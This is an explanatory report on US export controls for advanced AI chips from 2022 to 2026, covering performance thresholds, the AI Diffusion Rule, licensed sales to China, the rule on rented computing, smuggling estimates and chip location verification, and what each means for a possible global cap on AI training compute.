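# US export controls on AI chips and the prospects for a global cap on AI training compute

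## What the first US chip controls restricted, and how a global cap would differ (2022 to 2024)

An export control is a national law that requires a government licence to send listed goods, software or technology to certain places or users, or for certain uses. Since October 2022 the United States has applied such controls to the most powerful AI chips, mainly to keep them from China. A global cap on compute (the computing power used to train or run AI models) would be an international rule forbidding anyone from training an AI model with more than a set number of FLOP, which are arithmetic operations on decimal numbers. No such cap exists, but the US controls could serve as a model for one, a first step towards one, or a substitute that makes one less likely.

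Export controls limit who can obtain chips, whereas a global cap would limit how much compute anyone could use to train a model. US export law does not limit the size of training runs by an American company with a hundred thousand top chips, or by a Chinese company that bought its chips before the rules took effect. A global cap would hold both companies to the same limit, regardless of which chips they owned or how they obtained them.

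A cap is also harder to enforce, because an export licence applies to a sale, while a cap would apply to training runs that last weeks or months inside a building. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide the enforcement of an international AI agreement into three jobs: preventing new chips from escaping monitoring, finding chips already hidden, and making sure that known facilities obey the rules. Export controls help with the first, but Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that they assume an ability to check who uses a chip after its sale, and for what, and that the controls themselves do not provide this ability.

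### Why chips are controllable

Very few firms can make an advanced AI chip. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced logic chips, which do the calculating. Three firms, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside the logic and feeds it data. Each stage is a chokepoint because a government with power over these few firms can restrict supply to everyone else.

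Many steps in the chip supply chain have only one manufacturer, whereas each of the dual-use goods that nuclear exporting states monitor has between 6 and 59, according to a count cited in Haydn Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). Belfield and colleagues also estimate that fewer than 1 in 400,000 chips are state-of-the-art AI chips, so a government can restrict these without restricting the chips in phones and cars.

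Most of these firms are not American, which was a problem for Washington. The Wire China, which interviewed more than two dozen current and former US officials in 2025, traces the solution to a failed attempt to restrict sales to Huawei. In 2019 the first Trump administration put the Chinese company on the Entity List, a blacklist of buyers who need a licence for American technology. Suppliers kept selling to it, arguing that goods never shipped from the United States were not US exports. In 2020 the administration used the foreign direct product rule, which extends export controls to goods made abroad with US technology or equipment, to stop TSMC from supplying Huawei.

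The rule that the US wrote for AI chips in 2022 covers chips made abroad if they meet three conditions. First, the chip must be the direct product of specified US technology or software, or come from a plant whose essential equipment is. Second, it must exceed the performance limits in the US control list. Third, the seller must know that the chip, or a computer containing it, is bound for China. A Taiwanese factory therefore needs a licence from the US government to ship such a chip to a Chinese customer.

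This covered finished chips better than the machines that make them. The Commerce Department noted in its text that some foreign-made items "not subject to" US export regulations could still produce advanced chips. It tried to restrict their use by requiring a licence for Americans who support advanced chip production in China, but that requirement didn't cover a Dutch engineer servicing a Dutch machine. Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, later said she had to "make damn sure China can't just buy this stuff" from Japan, Korea or the Europeans.

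The US needed the Netherlands, home of ASML, and Japan, home of the toolmaker Tokyo Electron, to restrict exports of chipmaking tools too. Both hesitated, and the US went ahead without them in October 2022. They agreed to follow in January 2023, but never restricted as many tools or companies as the US wanted. Kazuto Suzuki, a professor at the University of Tokyo, told The Wire China that the Japanese government could accept the lost sales but "cannot accept conflict with the United States". In December 2024, the US extended the foreign direct product rule to chipmaking equipment made in other countries, but exempted the Netherlands and Japan.

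This is a mixed precedent for a cap. The United States had to press the friendly governments of the Netherlands and Japan to close the main gaps in its policy of denying technology to China. A cap would require both China and the United States to accept limits, and no one can put similar pressure on the United States.

### The October 2022 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, gave military and political reasons for the restrictions. According to its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), China was using advanced computing to speed up military decisions, design and test nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, and track its own citizens. In this account, AI matters as a means to those ends. The stated aims do not include the fear behind most cap proposals, that a sufficiently capable model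 could be catastrophic whoever trains it.

BIS put a chip on the control list if it met two tests at once:

- It could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more, counting both directions.
- Its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers involved, came to 4,800 or more.

The second test multiplies by bit length because a chip can usually do twice as many operations on numbers half as long. A chip that does 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers scores 4,800, and so does one that does 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers. The first test measures the speed of a chip's links because training a large model takes thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, so a fast chip with slow links is poorly suited to it.

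Exports of such chips to China now needed a licence, and BIS would review applications under a presumption of denial, which meant refusal for most buyers.

Nvidia's flagship chip of the time, the A100, only just met the limits. Nvidia's *A100 datasheet* lists 312 trillion operations per second at 16 bits and a link speed of 600 gigabytes per second. Multiplying the operations by the bit length gives a score of 4,992, which is 4 per cent over one limit. The link speed exactly equalled the other limit, which was enough for the chip to be restricted. The ban also covered the newer H100.

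Nvidia responded with the A800 and the H800, versions of the two chips for the Chinese market. Lenovo Press' *ThinkSystem NVIDIA A800 PCIe 4.0 GPUs* lists the A800 at 312 trillion operations per second, the same as the A100, so its score is also 4,992. Its links are slower, at 400 gigabytes per second, and that alone made it legal to export to China, because the controls covered only chips that reached both the performance and link-speed thresholds.

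Another part of the 2022 rule came closer to regulating use. BIS required a licence for chips and other listed items destined for a "supercomputer" in China, which it defined as a system with at least 100 petaflops (100 million billion operations per second) of 64-bit performance, or 200 petaflops of 32-bit performance, within 41,600 cubic feet. Like a training cap, this rule set a threshold for computing, but the threshold applied to a system's speed rather than to the total operations used in training. A system at half the threshold could do as much computation as one at the threshold by running for twice as long.

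### The October 2023 revision

A year later BIS deleted the link-speed test. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, notes that this was the very parameter around which Nvidia had designed its China chips. In its place the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) relied on a tidier version of the old processing score, total processing performance or TPP:

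TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate, in trillions per second, of multiplying two numbers and adding a third, the calculation that makes up most of AI training. The formula includes a 2 because datasheets list each multiply-and-add as two operations, so in practice one can multiply the datasheet speed by the bit length. If a chip handles several bit lengths, the highest result counts. The speed must be the "dense" one, not the higher figure that manufacturers quote for calculations in which the chip can skip zeros.

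The 2023 rule added a measure called performance density, which is TPP divided by the area in square millimetres of the chip's advanced logic. BIS wanted to stop buyers from combining many small chips to match the computing power of a banned one. For example, a chip of 800 square millimetres with a TPP of 6,400 has a density of 8. If it were divided into quarters, each would have a TPP of only 1,600, far below the 4,800 threshold, but the rule would still cover them because their density would still be 8.

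The limits came in two tiers. The upper tier covers chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, or with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. The lower tier covers chips with a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, or with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density from 3.2 up to 5.92. Under an exception for data-centre chips in the lower tier, a seller could ship to China if it notified BIS and the agency did not object within 25 days. Chips not designed or marketed for data centres, such as gaming chips, fall outside both tiers unless their TPP reaches 4,800.

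Applied to three chips, the two rules give these results:

| Chip | Speed at 16 bits (trillion operations per second) | TPP | Link speed (gigabytes per second) | October 2022 limits | October 2023 limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 312 × 16 = 4,992 | 600 | Caught | Caught |
| A800 | 312 | 312 × 16 = 4,992 | 400 | Not caught | Caught |
| H20 | 148 | 148 × 16 = 2,368 | 900 | Not caught | Not caught |

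Nvidia's next response was the H20. *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2023) revealed the chip on 9 November 2023, eight days before the new rule took effect, and reported that Nvidia already had samples. The H20's TPP is 2,368, by the speeds in Wccftech's *NVIDIA's China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores & 28% Lower Performance*, and its density is 2.9, by the figure in TweakTown's *NVIDIA's tweaked H20 AI GPU enters mass production in Q2 2024* (2024). A TPP of 2,400 or a density of 3.2 would have put the chip in the lower tier, and Nvidia would have had to give notice. Because the H20 was below both thresholds, Nvidia needed neither a licence nor the exception.

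The H20 is a much weaker training chip than the H100, which has a TPP of about 15,800, based on the 8-bit speed in SemiAnalysis' *Chip Specifications*. (Analysts often count other hardware in "H100-equivalents".) But neither tier measures memory, and Nvidia could restore fast links because the link test was gone. The H20 has more and faster memory than the H100. Patel and colleagues estimated that it would outperform the H100 by over 20 per cent at inference, the running of a model after training.

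Even for training, a developer limited to weaker chips can compensate by buying more of them. If chips average 40 per cent of their peak 16-bit speed, about 3,000 H100s could complete a training run of 10^25 FLOP, the size at which the European Union's AI Act imposes extra duties on developers, in a little under 100 days. Matching that time would take about 9,500 A800s or 20,000 H20s. The added expense in chips, electricity and engineering is serious and slows a developer down, but it does not set a maximum size for a run. A cap of 10^25 FLOP would forbid any larger run on all three chips.

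The revision also extended the licence requirement to the countries on three US lists (for national security concerns, missile proliferation and arms embargoes), with exemptions for close partners. BIS did this because it had learned that Chinese companies were buying chips through foreign subsidiaries and using data centres outside China. Most applications for the added countries would face a presumption of approval. The presumption of denial remained for China, Macau and other countries under a US arms embargo, and it also applied to their companies' subsidiaries in third countries. BIS asked for comments on the renting of chips through the cloud but did not restrict it.

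### What officials expected, and whether this was non-proliferation

US officials designed the controls to keep a lead over China. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's National Security Advisor, said in September 2022 that staying a couple of generations ahead was no longer enough and that the US must keep "as large of a lead as possible". According to The Wire China, officials hurried because they hoped to act before Chinese companies could buy H100s and while China's own chipmaking was still weak. Sullivan also spoke of a "small yard, high fence", meaning strict controls on a few items.

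Government officials agreed less on which chips to restrict. Raimondo's department proposed in 2023 to let Nvidia sell China a chip roughly equal to the A800, but the White House and the other agencies refused. By December 2024 she was calling the attempt to hold China back "a fool's errand". Dean Ball, a lead writer of the second Trump administration's AI plan, doubts the military rationale altogether and thinks the controls were always about economic competition.

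Belfield describes the October 2022 controls as the start of a "de facto non-proliferation regime" covering the most powerful AI chips. The controls were largely unilateral at first, but allies joined later, and they depend on Japan, the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea. The comparison with nuclear materials works for supply, since a small group of producers withholds a scarce input from outsiders. Belfield also judges the controls mostly successful at limiting China's access to top chips. That is fair for the A100 and H100 but less convincing for compute as a whole, because Nvidia sold China the A800 for a year and then the H20. Nvidia's revenue from China almost tripled between 2022 and 2024, even as China's share of its total sales fell from 21 to 13 per cent.

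The comparison is weaker on conditions for access. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a country import nuclear material if it accepts inspections. Under the chip controls, China cannot obtain H100s even if it accepts inspections or promises to train AI safely. Belfield concedes this, and treats the controls as a foundation on which states might later build an agreement with conditions.

The 2022 rule left room for a joint approach. In it, the Bureau of Industry and Security described its new control as "unilateral" and committed to replacing it if one of the existing multilateral export control groups adopted controls on the same technology. Instead, the Biden administration in its last days issued another US rule, the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have put sales of advanced AI chips worldwide under a US framework.

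## Country quotas, sales to China and rented computing (January 2025 to November 2026)

The AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS published five days before President Biden left office, came closer to a worldwide limit on compute than any US export control before it. It required a licence to send advanced AI chips to any country, and it put a number on how much computing power most countries could buy. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) divided the world into three groups:

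- The United States and 18 partners, among them Britain, Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan. Companies based there could generally go on buying chips without a licence if they certified that they would meet certain conditions.
- China, Macau and the other countries under a US arms embargo, for which the presumption of denial stayed in place.
- Every other country, including India, Brazil, Israel, Poland, Singapore and Switzerland. These middle-group countries got quotas.

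Each middle-group country could install licensed chips totalling up to 790 million TPP by the end of 2027. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the quota equalled about 50,000 H100s. BIS would normally approve licences up to that total and refuse them beyond it. The quota was the same for every country in the group, as ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* noted, so India's was no larger than Iceland's. A government could double its quota by giving Washington suitable security assurances.

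### Ways around the quota

A middle-group buyer could get chips outside the quota in two ways. The first was an exception for small orders, which let any customer receive up to 26,900,000 TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. The seller had to ship directly to the chips' owner and collect a certificate showing that the customer was still within its yearly limit. These orders didn't use up the quota because BIS counted only licensed chips against it.

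The other way was for a data-centre company to win approval as a "validated end user", which meant accepting security requirements and a review by several US agencies. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* explains that chips sent to approved companies did not count against the host country's quota either. These companies had their own limits instead.

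A cloud company from the United States or a partner country could get a single approval to build almost anywhere except China and the other embargoed countries. It could place no more than 25 per cent of its total AI computing power outside the United States and the partner countries, and no more than 7 per cent in any one of those other countries. An American company also had to keep at least half of its computing power in the United States.

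Companies from the middle group could apply for approval one country at a time. Each approved company had its own allowance in that country, which was set to rise from 633,000,000 TPP in early 2025 (about 40,000 H100s) to 5,064,000,000 in 2027 (about 320,000). BIS set these figures about 12 months behind the cluster size it expected the most advanced models to need. The allowance therefore limited companies relative to the leading developers, whereas a global cap would limit the leaders too.

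### The control on model weights

The rule also covered model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and needs to run. Exporting the weights of a model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP required a licence, with a presumption of denial outside the United States and its partners. Companies based in those countries could still store such weights in most of the world if they met security conditions. A new foreign direct product rule extended the control to models trained abroad on chips subject to US export law.

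BIS chose training compute as "a reasonable proxy" for what a model can do. A global cap on training would rest on the same reasoning, but BIS used the measure to control transfers of finished models. An American laboratory could train a 10^27 FLOP model at home without permission, and customers abroad could use it over the internet.

BIS exempted models whose weights the developer had published, along with closed models less capable than the best published one. It reasoned that nobody would bother to steal a model weaker than one they could download. The control's threshold would therefore rise whenever someone published a better model.

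The rule did not limit how much computing power American companies could have at home, or partner-country companies in their own countries, and it did not limit anyone's training runs. Even within a country's quota of 50,000 H100s, a single developer that held all the chips and ran them at 40 per cent of their peak 16-bit speed could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about two months. That was the threshold at which BIS considered a model's weights too dangerous to export freely.

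### The case for the rule, and its removal

Under a worldwide licence requirement, BIS would see where chips were going and who would use them, which would help it catch Chinese companies buying through foreign subsidiaries. The agency worried even more about model weights, because a thief who copies them once can send them anywhere.

The Bureau of Industry and Security also made an argument closer to the safety case for a cap. It said that slowing the spread of the largest clusters and newest weights would allow time to understand the risks of each generation of models and develop safeguards. It said these risks included non-experts making weapons of mass destruction, and quoted a warning in a presidential memorandum that harm could occur "even without malicious intent". The bureau had not made this argument for the 2022 controls. But the extra time would come from restricting foreign buyers,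 while American developers continued at full speed.

Nvidia objected that the rule would weaken American companies abroad without making the United States safer. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, warned that countries in the middle group would turn to Chinese suppliers. The European Commission complained that the rule treated EU members unequally, since 17 of the 27 were not on the partner list.

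Smith's warning was weak in the short run. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, and that most would go to China. The complaint about status was harder to answer, because the rule gave companies in Poland, a NATO ally, less access to chips than companies in neutral Ireland.

In May 2025, days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that the decision came amid protests from industry and US partners, and that the administration never fully set out the replacement. The text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months, leaving companies unsure which parts still applied.

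BIS formally removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026, including the control on model weights, but kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips. A later administration that wanted to restore worldwide licensing would therefore already have legal authority over chips made abroad.

### Selling to China for a share of the revenue

While the quotas for friendly countries lapsed, the US government tightened and then loosened its limits on China. Nvidia could sell the H20 to China without a licence until April 2025, when the government told the company it needed one and sales stopped. In July the administration said it would grant licences, and in August Nvidia and its rival AMD agreed to give the government 15 per cent of their revenue from such chips in China. Lawyers questioned whether this was legal, because the US Constitution forbids taxes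 on exports.

In December 2025 President Trump went further and announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with the government taking 25 per cent of the revenue. The H200 has more memory than the H100 but the same processor, so its TPP is the same, nearly seven times that of the H20.

The formal terms followed in January 2026, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). BIS replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips that had a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, and that were already on sale in the United States. An exporter had to certify, among other things, that:

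- its shipments of the chip to China and Macau would not exceed half of its shipments to customers in the United States;
- the exports would not delay any American order or take factory capacity from chips for American users;
- the Chinese buyer would screen anyone using the chips remotely;
- an independent American laboratory would test samples from every shipment, in the United States, before export.

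Case-by-case review applied only to exports from the United States, so a chip made in Taiwan would have to pass through the United States on its way to China. In the same week, Trump imposed a 25 per cent tariff on such chips as they entered the United States, so the government could collect its share as an import duty.

These terms undid much of the earlier policy. The new TPP limit was more than four times the 4,800 that had triggered a presumption of denial, and the limit on quantity was set relative to American sales. If American customers bought a million H200s, Nvidia could seek licences to send 500,000 to China, ten times the quota that the Diffusion Rule would have given India. The rule was also stricter on Chinese companies abroad than at home. A company such as Alibaba could get case-by-case review for H200s in Hangzhou, but faced a presumption of denial for the same chips in Malaysia.

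The Chinese government was reluctant to let companies buy Nvidia's chips. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security flaws in the H20, and officials then urged companies to avoid the chip. In January 2026 Reuters reported that customs officials were refusing entry to H200s. Later that month it reported that Beijing had approved a first batch for a few large companies.

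This weakens Belfield's idea of an agreement that would give states chips if they accept conditions. Such an offer is less attractive to a government that would rather build up its own chipmakers, and even less so when the United States allows companies to sell it the chips in return for a share of the price. But Chinese AI companies still wanted Nvidia's chips, and many were using them in other countries.

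### The rule on rented computing

Renting was legal because BIS did not treat providing computing capacity through the cloud as subject to its export regulations. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this position to advice BIS gave in January 2009. BIS confirmed it in 2014. A Chinese developer that could not import H100s could therefore rent thousands of them in a Malaysian data centre, if the centre's owner had obtained them lawfully.

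The rule of 19 November 2026 narrowed that gap. Unusually, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). (A presidential order now prescribes the term "super intelligence" for AI.) In *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS."

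Under the new rule, a seller needs a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre if it knows that the centre will provide more than 12,000,000 TPP to companies based in China, Macau or another embargoed country. A subsidiary counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent is Chinese. The requirement continues after the sale, so an operator that bought chips for European customers and later rents them to Chinese companies must get a licence before it exceeds the threshold. BIS reviews applications case by case.

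Operators cannot avoid the threshold by dividing a Chinese customer's chips between two connected buildings. Morrison Foerster explains that the rule adds up the chips in "linked data centres", meaning sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. A Chinese developer could apparently still rent 700 H100s from each of several unconnected operators, but networking those small clusters to train one large model could turn them into linked sites.

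Data centres that already provided more than the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions", according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which determine what shoppers and social media users see. The chips that run these systems can also train a language model, so enforcing the exemption requires knowing what a customer is using them for. Inspectors enforcing a global cap would face a similar problem.

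The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the seller files reports, so an American cloud company in Malaysia can keep receiving chips without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor must apply for one. The Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list, and BIS has threatened to impose import restrictions and tighter chip controls on countries that tolerate evasion.

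### How much training the threshold allows

BIS intends the rule to keep Chinese companies from renting enough computing power to train or run advanced models. The threshold of 12,000,000 TPP is equivalent to about 758 H100s, each with a TPP of 15,832.

An H100 has a peak speed of about 989 trillion FLOP per second at 16-bit precision. At 40 per cent utilisation it achieves about 396 trillion, so 758 of them achieve about 3 × 10^17 FLOP per second, or 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP a day. On those 758 chips, a training run of 10^24 FLOP would take about 39 days, and a run of 10^26 would take over ten years.

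The same arithmetic makes the Diffusion Rule's limits comparable with the new threshold. The times assume that one developer has all the chips in a single cluster, and the largest clusters are hard to run efficiently.

| Limit | TPP | H100s | Time for 10^25 FLOP | Time for 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rented to Chinese companies without a licence (2026 rule) | 12,000,000 | 758 | 13 months | 10.6 years |
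| Small orders, one customer's yearly limit (Diffusion Rule) | 26,900,000 | 1,700 | 6 months | 4.7 years |
| Quota of a middle-group country to 2027 (Diffusion Rule) | 790,000,000 | 50,000 | 6 days | 2 months |
| Approved middle-group company in one country, 2027 (Diffusion Rule) | 5,064,000,000 | 320,000 | 1 day | 9 days |

Of these limits, only the 2026 threshold and the small-order exception are low enough to make a training run of 10^26 FLOP impractical. The 2026 threshold works much like a training cap for a Chinese company that depends on one rented cluster. It does not apply to the company's chips in China, and BIS can license larger rentals.

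Early reports suggest that the rule will delay Chinese developers. Moonshot, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models, usually leaves six months between major releases. It expects the gap to grow to a year or longer if it loses all overseas computing, according to unnamed people cited in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026). The rule does not impose a complete cut-off.

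Another Chinese developer, Z.AI, had planned to release its GLM-5.5 model in November 2026. One of The Business Times' sources said the new rule could push the launch into 2027. The model was already late, partly because American companies had got better at preventing distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a stronger one. In the meantime, Z.AI released a model with 750 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), which it says performs as well as models with two to three trillion. If so, better design can partly make up for a shortage of compute.

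Moonshot may also have had computing power that a rule on renting would not affect. In July 2026 a White House official accused it of using banned Nvidia chips to build its Kimi K3 model (Stan, 2026, *White House*), but Nvidia's chief executive disagreed.

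## The Chip Security Act and the problem of knowing where chips are (May 2025 to December 2026)

The White House's accusation against Moonshot is hard to check because BIS rarely knows where a chip goes after export. A licence names a buyer and a destination, but the buyer can resell the chip or move it. In May 2025 Bill Huizenga, a Republican congressman from Michigan, and seven colleagues from both parties introduced the Chip Security Act, a bill to make exported AI chips easier to trace.

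### How many chips reach China illegally

*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimates that about 140,000 chips were smuggled to China in 2024. CNAS researchers extrapolated from press reports, using a model with separate channels for small and large orders. They couldn't observe most of the quantities involved, so they ran the model many times with a range of values for each. The estimate is the median of the resulting totals, which ranged from 10,000 chips to several hundred thousand. At the median, smuggled chips supplied about 10 per cent of the training compute that China acquired that year, but the share could have been anywhere from 1 to 40 per cent.

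A newer estimate is larger. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts the total through the end of 2025 at between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents, with a median of 660,000, or roughly a third of all China's AI computing power. Epoch AI, a research institute, reached this figure in two ways:

- It added up the chips in indictments and press investigations, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. It then adjusted for false allegations and for smuggling that nobody had detected, which gave a median of about 530,000.
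- It multiplied the number of sellers in China by the volume that each probably handled, which gave about 700,000.

The two results roughly agree, but they are not fully independent, since both rely on journalists' reporting and the second borrows from the CNAS model. The biggest unknown is how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI assumed, partly by analogy with tax evasion, that investigators and reporters detect about 25 per cent of all smuggling, and allowed for a range of 10 to 80 per cent.

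Trade statistics offer another way to estimate smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to a September 2026 analysis in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Also in September 2026, C4ADS (2026), a US research group, reported that restricted Nvidia chips were still reaching China.

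These numbers are discouraging for a global cap. At 40 per cent utilisation, about 29,000 H100s could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in 100 days. That is a tenth of Epoch AI's lowest figure for smuggled chips, and about 0.1 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. The smuggled chips are probably scattered among many buyers rather than gathered in one huge cluster. But inspectors could account for 99 per cent of the world's chips and still miss enough for a forbidden run.

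### The prosecutions of March 2026

In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three men affiliated with Super Micro, an American server maker, over an alleged scheme to divert $2.5 billion of servers containing Nvidia chips. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported that one of them was a co-founder of the company. Epoch AI notes that the indictment alleges that most of the servers went to China, but explicitly places only $510 million of them there. Prosecutors also allege that the scheme used deception to pass an on-site inspection.

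On 25 March the Justice Department announced another case, against two Americans and a Chinese national accused of plotting to send China Nvidia chips worth $170 million, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pass the Chip Security Act*. The next day, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved Huizenga's bill 42 to 0. The committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026) quotes its chairman, Brian Mast, as saying the bill was about "winning the AI Arms Race".

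### From a tracking requirement to a choice of checks

By then the bill was much looser than the original *Chip Security Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025). Huizenga revised it again in June 2026 and offered it as an amendment to the annual defence bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026).

| | May 2025 | March 2026 (committee) | June 2026 (amendment) |
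|---|---|---|---|
| Chips covered | Advanced chips on the control list, and computers containing them | Advanced AI chips under export control | Only those designed or marketed for data centres |
| Required check | Location verification | Audits, attestations, location verification or another method | The same choice |
| Deadline | 180 days | 1 year | 1 year |
| Reporting of diversion | Mandatory, within 180 days | Mandatory, within 1 year | Optional |
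| Study of further mechanisms | Due in 1 year; must examine workload verification | Due in 2 years | Due in 2 years; no mention of workload verification |
| Action after the study | Commerce must require what it finds appropriate | Commerce may do so | Commerce may do so |

The largest change is in what counts as a security mechanism. The 2025 bill required location verification (any method of checking that an exported chip is still where its buyer said it would be) for every covered chip. Later versions would let the Commerce Department instead accept periodic audits, or an American cloud company's periodic statement that it controls its chips and can account for all of them. After the committee vote, the Office of Rep. Bill Huizenga's *UNANIMOUS* still described the bill as requiring chipmakers to adopt "technical security measures", although the bill's text would let Commerce accept these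 weaker alternatives.

The committee did strengthen the reporting duty in one way. The 2025 bill required an exporter to report a chip only after obtaining credible information that someone had moved, diverted or tampered with it, so an exporter that never looked would have had nothing to report. The committee's version required a report whenever a check failed to confirm that a chip had not gone to a forbidden destination. The June amendment then made the duty optional by providing that the rule "may include" it.

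Workload verification means checking what kind of computation a chip is doing. It is the part of the 2025 bill most relevant to a global cap, because a cap would limit how owners use their chips rather than where they keep them. The June amendment would still allow Commerce to study workload verification, since it refers to "any other method" of preventing unauthorised use, but would not require it. The amendment also exempts every chip in the United States, where the largest training runs take place.

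### Timing a reply from the chip

Delay-based location verification relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light. Advanced AI chips already contain a unique cryptographic key with which they can prove their identity. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, describe a system that would work roughly like this:

1. A trusted "landmark" server at a known location sends the chip a fresh random number.
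2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back.
3. The server checks the signature, to be sure that the right chip replied, and records how long the exchange took.
4. Half of that time, multiplied by the speed of light, gives the greatest possible distance between the server and the chip.

Suppose a chip licensed for Malaysia replies to a server in Singapore in 10 milliseconds. The signal had at most 5 milliseconds to travel each way. Light covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so the chip must be within 1,500 kilometres of Singapore. Sanya, at the southern end of China's Hainan island, is almost 2,000 kilometres away, and a reply from there would take at least 13 milliseconds. In practice, signals in optical fibre travel at only about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply from Sanya would take about 20 milliseconds, plus any network delays.

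A fast reply shows that the chip is close to the server. A slow reply could mean that the chip is far away or that the network is congested, so someone would have to investigate those chips by other means. The method also needs servers near the chips. A reply in 10 milliseconds to a server in Tokyo would show only that the chip is within 1,500 kilometres, and parts of China are that close.

Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the chip software would cost under $1 million to develop and the servers between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year, which is trivial for Nvidia. Developers have built a rudimentary version for the H100, and Nvidia has confirmed that it is developing its own version, reportedly starting with its newer Blackwell chips. The method requires a chip to be running and connected to a network, so it does not work on chips in transit or in a warehouse. Avellar and Grunewald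 concede that a capable adversary could falsify its results. They recommend a central register of chips and many landmark servers near the riskiest countries.

### Inspections, customer checks and the shortage of staff

Avellar and Grunewald rated ten checks that BIS, exporters or outside auditors could introduce within about a year. "Novel" means that nobody yet uses the check to enforce export controls. These are eight of the ten:

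| Check | Maturity | Effectiveness | Access required |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | Established | High | Invasive |
| Return of randomly chosen chips | Novel | High | Relatively invasive |
| Delay-based location verification | Novel | High | Not invasive |
| Remote video inspection | Relatively established | Medium | Relatively invasive, for setup only |
| Enhanced customer checks | Established | Medium | Not invasive |
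| Export documents | Relatively established | Low | Not invasive |
| Comparing declared use with the customer's business | Relatively established | Low | Not invasive |
| Audits of the computing that cloud companies supply | Novel | Medium | Relatively invasive |

An on-site inspector compares the serial numbers of a sample of chips with the numbers reported to BIS. This comparison depends on good records, but BIS's records show how many chips a company has received over time, not how many it holds now. Inspections are also expensive, so Avellar and Grunewald would reserve them for risky exports and suspicious results from other checks.

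With random returns, inspectors would not have to travel to the chips. BIS would pick a chip by its serial number and give the owner a day or two to send it to a nearby American embassy or consulate. Removing a chip is less disruptive than it sounds, because data centres routinely remove faulty ones. One American supercomputing centre replaced about 0.45 per cent of its A100s and H100s a year.

Customer checks before a sale can expose a buyer's hidden links to a banned company, but they do not reveal what happens to the chips afterward.

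The three checks rated highly all concern where a chip is. The checks in the last two rows of the table, which concern how customers use their computing power, are rated lower. An audit of a cloud company could show that a customer rented 50,000 chips for three months. That would be useful evidence of a large training run, but it would not show whether the customer trained one model or several.

Any of these checks would add work for BIS, which already has too little money. According to CNAS, BIS's total budget was $191 million in 2025, and its enforcement budget had shrunk in real terms even as it gained new duties. CNAS estimated that smugglers in three reported cases probably made more than twice what BIS spends on export enforcement in a year. The Trump administration has since requested $450 million for 2027, which Avellar and Grunewald think would still not be enough. They therefore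 want exporters and independent auditors to do much of the checking, though BIS has no system for accrediting auditors.

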